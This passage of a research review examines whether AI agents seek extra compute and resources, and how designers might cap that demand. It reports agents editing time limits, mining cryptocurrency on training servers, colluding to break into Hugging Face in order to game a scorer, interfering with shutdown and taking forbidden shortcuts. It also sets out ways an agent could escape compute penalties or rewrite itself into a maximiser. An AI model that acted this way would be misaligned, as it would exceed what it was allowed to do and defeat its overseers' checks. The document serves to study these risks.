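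When a model decides for itself how long to reason, training has shaped that decision. If training rewards only correct answers, nothing discourages long reasoning, whereas a penalty for length teaches the model to stop sooner. After training, users can choose a higher or lower effort setting, and researchers can cut the model's reasoning short or make it continue. A model may therefore reason at length on an easy question only because training didn't penalise length, or stop early on a hard one because the penalty was too large. Neither behaviour is good evidence of what the model would do if it had to draw on a limited compute budget of its own.

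Habits from training could still carry over to new situations, as the students' everyday habits seem to have carried over to the laboratory. A model that has learned to keep trying until something stops it might also keep trying in a setting where nothing stops it. But using the whole budget isn't strong evidence of such a habit, because an optimiser would also use every ticket if tickets were free.

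A version of the students' experiment could tell these possibilities apart. An agent would choose when to stop and could use the compute it saved on other scored tasks. Experimenters would vary the value of compute on those tasks and the number of candidate plans. A satisficer with a fixed standard would keep it throughout, an optimiser would change its standard with the value of compute but not with the number of candidates, and an agent that searched as the students did would respond to both. To learn whether an agent would also try to *acquire* compute, the experimenters would have to give it a way to get more than its allowance. The students couldn't buy more time, and the agents in the Erdős test worked in containers with no network connection.

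## Tests and incidents in which AI agents sought more resources

The agents in the Erdős test had no way to get more than their allowance. Other agents have found a way, usually because of somebody's oversight, and some have used it. There is now good evidence that AI agents sometimes take time, computing power or information that nobody gave them, but much less about how often they do it or whether they needed what they took.

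### A time limit and a cryptocurrency mine

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system from the company Sakana AI that designs machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. The developers limited how long each experiment could run. In some cases (the developers don't say how many), when an experiment went over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

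The system tests ideas by running experiments, so giving a slow experiment more time would have produced information about whether the idea worked. But the system had written the experiment itself and could have shortened it without breaking any rule. Imitation of programmers explains raising the time limit about as well as need does. Programmers often respond to a timeout error by raising the timeout, and the code used to train the language model probably contains many examples of this.

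In another run, the system wrote code that kept relaunching itself until somebody stopped it by hand. In a third, it filled nearly a terabyte of storage by saving its progress after every step. These runs used far more resources than anyone intended, but they look like programming mistakes. Heavy use is weak evidence that an agent sought more resources unless it also did something in order to get them, such as editing the time limit.

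*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a later case involving computing power itself. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported suspicious traffic, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining, from servers used to train ROME, a language-model agent for software tasks. The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the times of the alerts matched training episodes in which the agent was running code. ROME had used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine.

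The alerts came from multiple runs, but the developers don't say how many, or how many runs there were in total. They say that no prompt asked for mining and that the tasks didn't require it. They call such behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of reinforcement learning, which is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

That description goes further than the evidence. An agent that was short of computing power for planning would be foolish to use it for mining, which ties up processors and doesn't help with any software task. Mined currency could in principle pay for more hardware, but the developers report no sign that the agent meant to buy any. It might equally have reproduced a mining program from its training data, or happened to try an action that its training didn't discourage. ROME clearly used compute without permission, but the case provides very little evidence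 about whether planning creates a demand for compute.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

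The most detailed independent account of the agents' reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without using the specified flaw. But they had read the paper about the benchmark, and believed that an automated scorer would review their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. METR judged that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues, such as records of earlier runs. They also took over someone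 else's cloud machine, which gave them some compute and easier access to the internet.

The agents didn't need to break into another company to pass. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks. Hundreds of agents broke in without finding out whether there was such a scorer. The attack also couldn't have helped them do the impossible tasks as set, because no information could make the specified flaw lead to the flag. They had already worked out enough to report that those tasks were impossible.

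OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it started, but 700 out of tens of thousands is at most a few per cent. Among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The rates differ so much partly because agents tended to find the board while already looking for a way to cheat.

METR used AI agents to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

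| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer in about 60 of them and solutions or records in about 30. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully, but the two most common motives are both about information, so confusing one with the other wouldn't change the overall pattern.

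Some agents weighed information much as decision theory recommends. One considered an experiment that might reveal more about the scorer but could spoil its own attempt. It dropped the idea after estimating that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and carried a risk of perhaps more than 20%. Another agent had a large budget left and was reluctant to end its run early for a similar experiment. But it believed that the scorer would fail it whatever it did, and it went ahead after reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". An agent with no acceptable plan can be expected to act this recklessly because it has nothing to lose.

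Other evidence fits this explanation less well. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. The share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them found a way to read Hugging Face's files, although no agent's task had become harder. The rise could be opportunism, but a planner should also seek more information when it becomes easier to get, so the timing doesn't rule out need as the cause.

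It is harder to explain why agents ran experiments whose results they would never see. An agent that cares only about its own task has no reason to end its run to help the others. One researcher told METR that the agents had in some cases been trained to collaborate with other agents, which might explain it. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. If it was also persistent in Simon's sense, it would keep looking for a way to pass an impossible task.

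A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that talking to other agents, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do that. This is close to the usual argument for instrumental convergence, and it explains most of what METR found, though not the agents that gave up their own chances of success.

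METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Until this is known for these agents, the transcripts can show the reasons they gave, but not why those reasons led them to break into a company's computers.

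### Tests that offer a shortcut

Incidents rarely have a comparison group, but a designed test can include one. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten AI models on seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because the team's budget has run short, and the agent can move credits from another team without approval. In another, the agent has to submit a training job before a deadline and can use an account with a larger allowance of graphics processors. In a third, it has to finish some analyses before the machine it is using shuts down, and it can interfere with the shutdown.

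The agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Three tasks accounted for 73 of these cases: the budget task, the task with the closing machine, and one about continuing a software release during maintenance. The other four tasks, including the one with the graphics processors, produced 13 cases in 960 runs.

Each task had eight versions, with 210 runs per version. The table shows six of these versions, with counts calculated from the reported differences where necessary.

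| Version | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 of 210 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 of 210 |
| The same, but the rule is vague | 14 of 210 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 of 210 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 of 210 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 of 210 |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, while telling agents that success was critical had none. When the shortcut was permitted, agents nearly stopped using it once it was no longer useful. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also used a model to help review the transcripts of all 86 cases. In 83, the agent seemed to be taking the shortcut to complete its task, and in 74 of those it had tried the official route first.

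These results support the idea that agents seek resources when they need them, but need alone seldom led them to break the rules. Even when the official route was blocked, the agents did not use the forbidden shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team to cover the shortfall. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

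In a follow-up with two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most cases, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when they also had an approved way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of the policy had the same effect. The samples are small, but the effect of the reporting option fits Simon's distinction between a chooser that can lower its standard and one that must keep searching.

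None of the tasks offered the agent more compute for its own planning. The credits kept a service running, and the graphics processors would have been used to train another model. The agent could work out a plan with what it had, but the plan required a resource it wasn't supposed to take. Wentworth's argument was about plans of this kind. The results are therefore better evidence about what working plans contain than about the resources needed to find them.

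### What training does to the rate

An older type of test examines what models write instead of what they do. Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks, in 2025. A second model judges whether each answer contains reasoning associated with behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, breaking into computers or running copies of oneself.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave these tasks to a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. The later stages used reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. The rate of power-seeking rose from 25% before preference training and reinforcement learning to a peak of 46% early in the reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end. The rate should have kept rising if this kind of training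 steadily taught models to seek power. A larger version of the model started at 36% and ended at 22%.

The peak is doubtful, because when Alparslan and colleagues had a second model judge the same answers, the two judges agreed on only 55% of those at the peak. That is hardly better than chance, since one judge said yes to 46% of the answers, and a judge answering at random would agree with it between 46% and 54% of the time. The judges agreed on 88% of the final model's answers, but the second judge could have reached the same figure by saying no to every answer.

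The final OLMo-3 model produced fewer such answers, according to the main judge. But these were text answers in a test with nothing to acquire, and the model's training had rewarded correct answers to self-contained problems. During training, ROME ran code on servers with a lot of spare hardware, so the falling rate in OLMo-3 is little reassurance about agents like ROME.

### Need, habit, scores and misunderstandings

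Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave every model the same tasks. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Need can't explain the difference, because it was the same for every model. The cause must be something about the models themselves, most likely their training.

A habit can also look like a response to need. If training has taught a model to look for a workaround whenever the normal route fails, it will seek more resources mostly when that route is blocked. An agent that worked out each time whether the resources were worth taking would do the same. The two would behave differently only in unfamiliar situations, where the habit may lead to poor choices.

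Training that rewards passing tests is a more specific explanation, and it fits the Hugging Face agents well. An agent that wants to pass can use information about the scorer, even though that information doesn't help anyone find a real security flaw. Such an agent would want to know how its work was graded whether the task was chess, chemistry or deliveries. This would look like instrumental convergence among agents with different goals, when the agents had all learned the same goal from being graded.

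Some cases may come from misunderstood limits. Making the rule vague raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 14 in 210 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models sabotaged their own shutdown while working on simple maths problems, apparently to gain time. A later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. Agents can also exceed limits they have been told about. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), two small models exceeded a stated turn limit, generally by the largest percentage when the limit was tightest. This may reflect greater need or poorer judgement, but one extra turn is also a larger percentage of a small limit.

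Misunderstanding doesn't explain the worst cases. The Hugging Face agents misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, but many knew that the attack was not allowed. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server". In 69 of the 83 cases that reviewers confirmed in the workplace tests, the agent had opened the relevant policy before taking the shortcut.

### The cases that people hear about

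The best-known incidents can't show how often agents seek extra resources, because people report incidents that surprise them. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes of unexpected AI behaviour, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. They checked the accounts for accuracy and mostly left out staged tests of whether a model would misbehave. The collection is good evidence that unexpected behaviour happens outside staged tests. But if an agent took extra compute once in 100,000 runs, a laboratory that carried out ten million runs would have about 100 incidents to choose from, and the three most striking would look much the same as if the rate were one in ten.

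Published reports can also understate how often agents seek resources. ROME's developers learned about the mining from a firewall alert, and an agent that used an idle processor might never set one off. Companies also have reasons not to disclose incidents. METR acknowledges that it considered whether its report would discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected its drafting and redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objects to the restrictive terms on which OpenAI gave access and wants the law to require independent investigations of serious incidents. Refusals are much less likely to become news, but another commenter points to an agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

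The most useful missing figure for judging whether need drove agents to the message board is how many agents with possible tasks joined it. METR reports that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. If 35% of all tasks were impossible and 80% of the agents on the board had impossible tasks, an agent with an impossible task would have been about seven times as likely to join as an agent with a possible one. If instead only 35% of the agents on the board had impossible tasks, impossibility would have made no difference. METR's transcripts come from agents that used the board or showed other signs of the attack, so the comparison also requires data on the other agents.

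### An experiment to separate need from habit

A better test would offer extra compute that the agent could use for its own search. Suppose the delivery agent has ten minutes on one server and can see a second server that it has no permission to use. It can also ask for more time, or report that it found no acceptable schedule. The experimenters would vary whether the agent can find one in ten minutes and whether the second server would help it search.

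| Situation | A plan satisficer that acts on need | An agent with a fixed habit of taking compute |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable schedule found, second server would help | Leaves it alone | Takes it |
| None found, second server would help | May take it | Takes it |
| None found, second server can't help | Leaves it alone | Takes it |

A bounded-goal maximiser might take the server in the first situation too, to raise its chance of success from 95% to 96%. The third situation is therefore the cleaner test, since a useless server would help neither kind of planner. The agent would have to know that the server was useless, so the experimenters should let it try the server on a practice problem first.

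Researchers could test whether an agent takes extra compute out of habit or because it expects the compute to help. For example, they could make a second server slow the search down instead of speeding it up, and explain this clearly in the instructions. An agent that considers what the server would do should stop taking it, while one that follows a rule learned in training may continue. Researchers could also train two copies of the same model, one on tasks where extra compute helps and one on tasks where it never does, and then give both the same new task.

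The other explanations need their own controls. The experimenters could tell the agent that the grader will accept any schedule. An agent that wants a pass will then stop at once, while one that wants the parcels delivered will keep searching. To control for misunderstandings, the experimenters could ask the agent before it starts what it is allowed to use, and analyse separately the runs in which it answers incorrectly.

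The number of runs needed depends on how rare the behaviour is. By the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 runs per situation would be enough to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 18%, which is roughly the difference that blocking the official route made. Distinguishing 2% from 4% would take about 1,100 runs per situation.

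## Proposals for capping the demand

The delivery firm could add a penalty for computing to its agent's objective, or it could leave the objective alone and cut off the server after ten minutes. The difference matters if the agent can ever remove the limit. It would remove the cut-off whenever more time might help, but it would keep the penalty, because its current objective counts the extra computing that would follow as a loss. Proposals for making planners modest use both kinds of limit. Some restrain the search for a plan, while others restrain checking it or preparing for later plans.

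### A charge for thinking

A real agent's thinking runs on a chip that is part of the world, so its objective can refer to that thinking. In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Kinniment, who devised the ticket machine, uses this fact to propose penalising the agent for the compute it uses. The agent still maximises its objective, but like the ticket buyer, it stops searching once it finds a good-enough plan.

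The charge directly limits finding and checking, but its effect on preparing is mixed. Suppose a traffic model takes 100 minutes of computing to build and saves one minute a day. An agent that expects to write schedules for five years should build the model, because doing so lowers the agent's total charge. The charge does not reduce the demand for information and may increase it, since a good map or a dispatcher's advice can replace a lot of searching.

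Kinniment thinks a penalty on computation might even lead an agent to switch itself off. She imagines an agent that solves increasingly difficult puzzles and can go back to correct its answers. Once it is confident in its answers, the penalty for further computing outweighs the gain, so it does best to stop computing. If the puzzles are too hard or the penalty is too high, it does best to give up as soon as it realises this. Suppose the delivery agent's penalty for staying on overnight to watch for road closures equals 1% of the value of a successful day. The agent should stay on if watching has a 3% chance of preventing a failed day, but switch itself off if the chance is 0.5%. Omohundro, by contrast, expected a chess robot to resist being switched off.

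The charge is hard to set correctly. Suppose a schedule is worth 1 if it is acceptable and 0 otherwise, and a fraction p = 0.001 of schedules are acceptable. An agent that knows p will search until it succeeds if the charge is 0.0009 per candidate, but won't search at all if the charge is 0.0011. No charge in between produces a moderate search, and a firm that doesn't know p can't tell which of the two outcomes a given charge will produce.

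Kinniment doubts that designers can cleanly separate planning from carrying out the plan, so in practice the charge would probably cover the compute used for both. The agent would then favour plans that take little compute to carry out. It might choose a fixed schedule over one that reroutes the vans during the day, even if the fixed schedule gets fewer parcels there on time. Raising the charge to shorten the search would make this bias worse.

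### Escaping the charge

An agent can avoid the charge by doing its thinking somewhere else. If the firm charges for computing on its own server, the agent can rent another server or build a second agent that isn't charged. Kinniment raises this objection herself and sees no easy way to word the charge so that it covers thinking the agent delegates but not all the thinking that people will do in future. One commenter suggests charging for negentropy, roughly the usable order in the physical world, which ordinary computers use up wherever they are. Human brains use it up too, so the charge would still be hard to word.

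Kinniment responds that even a badly worded penalty on search may partly prevent the agent from escaping it. Until the agent has delegated something, the penalty still applies to its search, so it takes one of the first good-enough actions it finds. If few of these actions are ways to delegate, it will probably do something else, even though delegating would score much better. But if it escapes the penalty completely, it returns to full maximising at the next step. If the chance of escape is constant at each step, it will almost certainly escape eventually.

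If an agent has a 0.1% chance per step of ceasing to be bound, the probability that it is still bound after n steps is 0.999ⁿ. About 90% of agents remain bound after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000 and fewer than 1% after 5,000. To keep 99% of them bound for 1,000 steps, designers would have to reduce the chance to about one in 100,000 per step.

The chance of escaping may also rise over time. Suppose one candidate action in 10,000 is a way to delegate, and the agent takes such an action whenever it finds one. An agent that looks at 10 candidates per step has a 0.1% chance of escaping at each step. If it finds a way to get some of its computing free and starts looking at 100, the chance rises to about 1%, and fewer than one such agent in 20,000 is still bound after another 1,000 steps. Kinniment warns that this kind of cycle could cause sharp, hard-to-predict changes in behaviour.

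All these figures assume that the agent finds delegation by chance. But for a system trained on human code, renting a server may be one of the first plans it generates, much as raising the time limit seems to have been for the AI Scientist.

### Penalties during training

Designers can also penalise computation during training, so that the finished system computes less without having to weigh the penalty as it runs. Kinniment's example is Alex Graves's Adaptive Computation Time. The network has an extra output that sets the probability that it continues computing, and training penalises both computing time and mistakes. PonderNet, a later method, adds an incentive to explore.

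Length penalties for reasoning models work in much the same way. These models write out their working in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training deducts something for each one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and training deducts 0.02 for every 1,000 tokens. Another 4,000 tokens would be worth writing if they raised the chance of a right answer from 70% to 80%, because the expected gain of 0.10 exceeds the penalty of 0.08. A further 4,000 that raised it only to 84% would not be. A problem that takes 60,000 tokens incurs a penalty of 1.2, more than the answer earns, so the model learns to give up on it even if it could have solved it.

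Another approach is to state a length or budget in the prompt and reward the model for keeping to it. The user can then set a higher limit for a hard problem, but models don't always comply, as with the small models that overran their turn limits.

Such a penalty limits only the computation that the training counts. A command of twenty tokens can start a search program that runs all night on another machine, so a model might use a lot of computation while writing very little. The model may also have only a habit of stopping early, not a preference for computing less. Its goals would then give it no reason to keep that habit.

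### Budgets, deadlines and cheap goals

A fixed budget is the simplest cap, and the firm can impose one without changing the agent's goals. It limits finding and checking, and it also limits preparing if the agent can't save unused compute for later. However, some tasks will go undone. If the delivery agent can consider 3,000 candidate schedules and one in a thousand is acceptable, it finds no acceptable schedule on 5% of days. If acceptable schedules are ten times rarer on busy days, it finds none on 74% of busy days. A budget large enough for busy days will be far too large for quiet ones. A plan satisficer will leave the excess unused, while a bounded-goal maximiser will use it for rechecking.

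A budget doesn't change how much computation the agent would use if allowed. An agent that has found nothing and can't report failure has as much reason as before to look for a second server. In the workplace tests, two Gemini models took forbidden shortcuts much less often when they had an approved way to report being stuck. A budget should therefore work better when the agent has been told that "I found nothing in the time" is an acceptable answer.

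Readers of *Superintelligence 12* proposed stricter versions. One reader would limit the energy an agent may use, the area it may touch, and the processing cycles it may use to work out how to make its paperclips. This reader would also let the agent settle for 89% to 95% certainty. Another reader would limit the total energy the agent uses, and thinks a limit on the rate would be more likely to go wrong. That seems right, because an agent limited only in its rate can use any amount of energy if it waits long enough. But the total would have to include everything under the agent's control, so the firm would again have to decide which computing counts as the agent's. One commenter notes that Bostrom discusses very similar ideas at length and still expects such an AI to be extremely difficult to constrain.

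Short horizons mainly limit how much an agent prepares. An agent whose goal covers only the next 30 days has no reason to spend 100 minutes on a traffic model that saves one minute a day. The drawback for the firm is that the agent will repeat the same searches every month.

A tight deadline can also increase the demand for hardware. Suppose a server examines 50 schedules a minute, and the agent has to examine 3,000 to be 95% sure of finding an acceptable one. The agent needs one server if it has an hour and six if it has ten minutes.

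*Superintelligence 12* also recommends goals that take few resources to fulfil, which leave an agent little reason to prepare. Owners can reduce the resources a goal needs by dividing it, perhaps by asking for one neighbourhood's route at a time. They then have to decide how to divide the town, and a bad division may leave no acceptable schedule. This moves part of the planning from the agent to its owners, who may want to use a computer for it.

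### An agent in a sealed room

It is possible to design a maximiser for which outside resources are useless. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe one called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence:

- Its computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1.
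- It chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode, which has a time limit.
- Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any steps that were left earn nothing.
- BoMAI therefore can't affect the outside world until it has received every reward it cares about.

A takeover of the world's computers would come too late to earn BoMAI any reward, whether it used them to find a plan, check it or prepare for the next one. The room is an external limit, but while it stays sealed, BoMAI also has no incentive to seek resources outside it. If the room leaked, that incentive would return, because outside help could then arrive during the episode. The argument doesn't apply to resources inside the room. In theory BoMAI needs none, since Cohen and colleagues assume that it finds the best plan however much computation that takes, but a practical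 version might well have an incentive to use more of the computer next to it.

BoMAI still has to learn how the world works, but an agent that gathered information for later episodes would be preparing for them, so Cohen and colleagues use a separate rule for exploration. In some episodes a human mentor picks the actions and BoMAI learns from the results. The probability of such an episode, x, is the information BoMAI expects to gain from it multiplied by a constant η, up to a maximum of 1. The expected gain in information is then at least x²/η per episode. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, H, so over its whole life the values of x² add up to at most ηH on average, and its demand for the mentor's time falls toward zero. If ηH is 100, for example, x can be 10% or more in at most 10,000 episodes on average.

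BoMAI is far from practical use. It has to consider an enormous range of possible models of the world, and Cohen and colleagues call it "not remotely tractable". They prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, but the operator has to grade all its work before leaving the room. A delivery agent of this kind would earn its reward for a schedule that convinced the operator, hours before anyone knew whether the parcels had arrived. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing whether or not it is correct. As one remedy, they suggest asking it in the next episode for the best argument that a proposal will fail.

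BoMAI could also misunderstand what its reward is. The computer stores the operator's reward in memory, and BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is the stored number rather than the one the operator gave. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changed the stored number. Both beliefs fit BoMAI's experience equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

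Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that predicting outside events as well takes more memory. If so, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as the memory penalty increases. This guarantee does not cover early episodes. The evidence for the assumption is slight and comes from a public leaderboard, where memory use among the better-performing programs increased with the size of the environment.

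### Drawing from what people would do

A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the best of a set of ordinary actions. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research group. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), designers start with a trusted distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

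An agent can choose an action from the top fraction q by drawing actions until one ranks that high, which takes 1/q draws on average. *Explained Simply* describes a simpler method that is almost as good: draw N actions and take the best. With 100 draws, the best is in the top 1% about 63% of the time. Either way, q determines how much the agent searches, even if compute gets cheaper.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is in the trusted distribution. The expected harm from anything its objective overlooks is therefore at most 100 times what it would be if the agent sampled its actions from that distribution. If dispatchers take over the payroll computers once in a million schedules, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. Taylor proved that no other method with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected score on the objective.

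This protection gets weaker as the task gets harder. Suppose one schedule in a thousand is acceptable and the agent ranks the acceptable ones highest. They make up a tenth of the top 1%, so a quantilizer with q at 0.01 succeeds 10% of the time. To succeed 95% of the time, it needs a q of about 0.00105, which takes about 950 draws and allows unwanted actions to become about 950 times as likely.

Long tasks cause a similar problem. If an agent quantilizes each of five decisions with q at 0.1, it can make a particular sequence of actions 100,000 times as likely as before. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequential decisions, under an assumption about the independence of costs, and shows that the computation takes polynomial time and is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation. The result doesn't suggest that the computation is much easier either, so an agent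 that plans this way may behave less strangely than a maximiser without needing much less compute.

A quantilizer's base distribution is hard to obtain. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that designers need one they can sample many times without ever getting a bad action. A distribution based on people's habits may not limit the demand for computation enough. If one dispatcher in 50 rents an extra server, and renting one improves the schedule, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could rent one every day.

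### Aiming for enough and no more

A quantilizer still treats more utility as better, whereas the agent in *Aspiration-based designs* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target, so overshooting is as much a failure as falling short. In the paper's example, a household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep five in reserve, so when it has x apples left it sends the agent to buy 21 + (5 − x).

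An agent with a target for the average number of apples it collects could meet it by tossing a weighted coin to decide whether to collect as many as possible or as few as possible. Heitzig and colleagues call this catastrophic for safety, because an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate might randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their method calculates the range of average totals that are still achievable after each action, and uses these ranges to find less extreme actions that keep the target achievable.

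Suppose the target is 2.5 apples on average, and a market sells packs of three, of which the agent can buy one or two. Walking there always works, so it yields between 3 and 6 apples. The bus arrives in time two times in three, so it yields between 2 and 4 on average. Staying at home yields none. If the agent is choosing between the bus and staying at home, it takes the bus, because the bus's range includes 2.5. If it reaches the market, it raises its target to 3.75 to make up for the times the bus is late. It meets this new target on average by buying one pack with 75% probability and two packs otherwise.

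An agent that aims for an exact chance of success, such as 95%, has no reason to push it to 96%, so it lacks the bounded-goal maximiser's reason for endless checking. But it will also reject results its owners would like. If the delivery agent must succeed exactly 95% of the time and can choose between a schedule that works 99% of the time and one that works 90% of the time, it has to use the worse schedule four times in nine. Widening the target to "anything from 95% up" would solve that, but the agent would then be free to maximise.

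The method doesn't reduce the computation needed to find a plan. Before it acts, the agent works out the highest and lowest average totals it could get from each state, so it solves both the maximiser's problem and a minimiser's. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to several quantities at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most a euro each. With d quantities, the agent needs d + 1 reference policies whose results surround the target. If each new policy's results lay in a random direction from the target, finding a suitable set would take 2d + 1 attempts on average, or seven for three quantities. The rest of the preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states, so it is fast only if the model of the world is small.

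A firm could include computing among the quantities it specifies, asking for 94% to 96% success with at most ten minutes of server time. This would limit the compute the agent uses to carry out its plan, but not the large calculation before its first action. Dima and colleagues also suggest that the agent use its remaining freedom of choice for safety, for example by avoiding states from which it could throw its surroundings into disorder. They mention a preference for actions from which the agent learns more when its model is imperfect, which would give it a new demand for information.

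### Becoming a maximiser, or building one

A satisficer that can rewrite itself may not remain a satisficer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues as follows:

- A satisficer wants the expected value of some quantity to reach a certain level.
- A maximiser of the same quantity would expect at least as much of it, because it always makes the choice that is best by that measure.
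- A strategy that reaches the level may be complicated, while turning into a maximiser may be simple.
- So turning into a maximiser is often the easiest way to reach the level, and nothing in the satisficer's goal counts against it.

He concludes that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers have very carefully ruled out every variant of this move. Rewriting saves less effort than it seems to, because the new maximiser still has to find the complicated strategy on the same computer. It is an easy option only for an agent that doesn't count its successor's thinking as its own. An agent can escape Kinniment's charge in the same way.

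A commenter on Armstrong's post describes a game show in which a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting herself. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she refuses the 9. She knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she expects 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and expect 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

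A plan satisficer that judged whole plans in advance could plan to refuse the 9. It would then behave exactly like a maximiser, but only because this game has just one good-enough strategy. The two can still differ where many plans are acceptable. Armstrong adds that a satisficer with limited reasoning might rewrite itself as a maximiser as a precaution if it doubted that it could work out every strategy beforehand, in which case a shortage of compute would be a reason for the change.

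Some commenters object to how Armstrong defines a satisficer. An agent that wants the *expected* number of paperclips to reach 9 would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because that is 10 on average. An agent that values only the first 9 would refuse that gamble, and would find a paperclip maximiser a poor replacement for itself. Armstrong replies that this second agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function. He is right, but his argument is then needed only for agents that actually stop at a level.

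An agent that seeks a good-enough plan gains nothing by rewriting itself once it has one. While it is still searching, becoming a maximiser is one of the plans it could choose. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents penalise it for being a maximiser, and an AI system under supervision may usually face such a penalty. One commenter suggests that a satisficer might prefer modest requests because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition.

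Even without opposition, Armstrong's argument shows only that a satisficer would accept rewriting itself as a maximiser, not that it would do so. Its choice depends on which acceptable plan it finds first. If one in a thousand of the plans it accepts would turn it into a maximiser, and it makes a new plan every day, about 37% of such agents would still be satisficers after 1,000 days. Armstrong's point about simplicity suggests that the share of such plans could be much higher, since agents with little compute tend to try simple plans first.

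Preventing a satisficer from changing its own code isn't enough, because it can build a separate maximiser. A commenter who had written about this in 2009 considers it the real problem. The satisficer builds a machine to gather resources and stops once it reaches its standard, but the machine keeps gathering them unsupervised.

Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents have some defence against handing their decisions to a maximiser. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will rarely do so if the action is very unusual under the trusted distribution. An aspiration-based agent that has to hit a target exactly would usually miss it if it built a maximiser, because the maximiser would overshoot. Neither defence covers every successor. For example, the aspiration-based agent could build a machine that hit the target on average by tossing a coin between two extremes.

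### Walls around a willing agent
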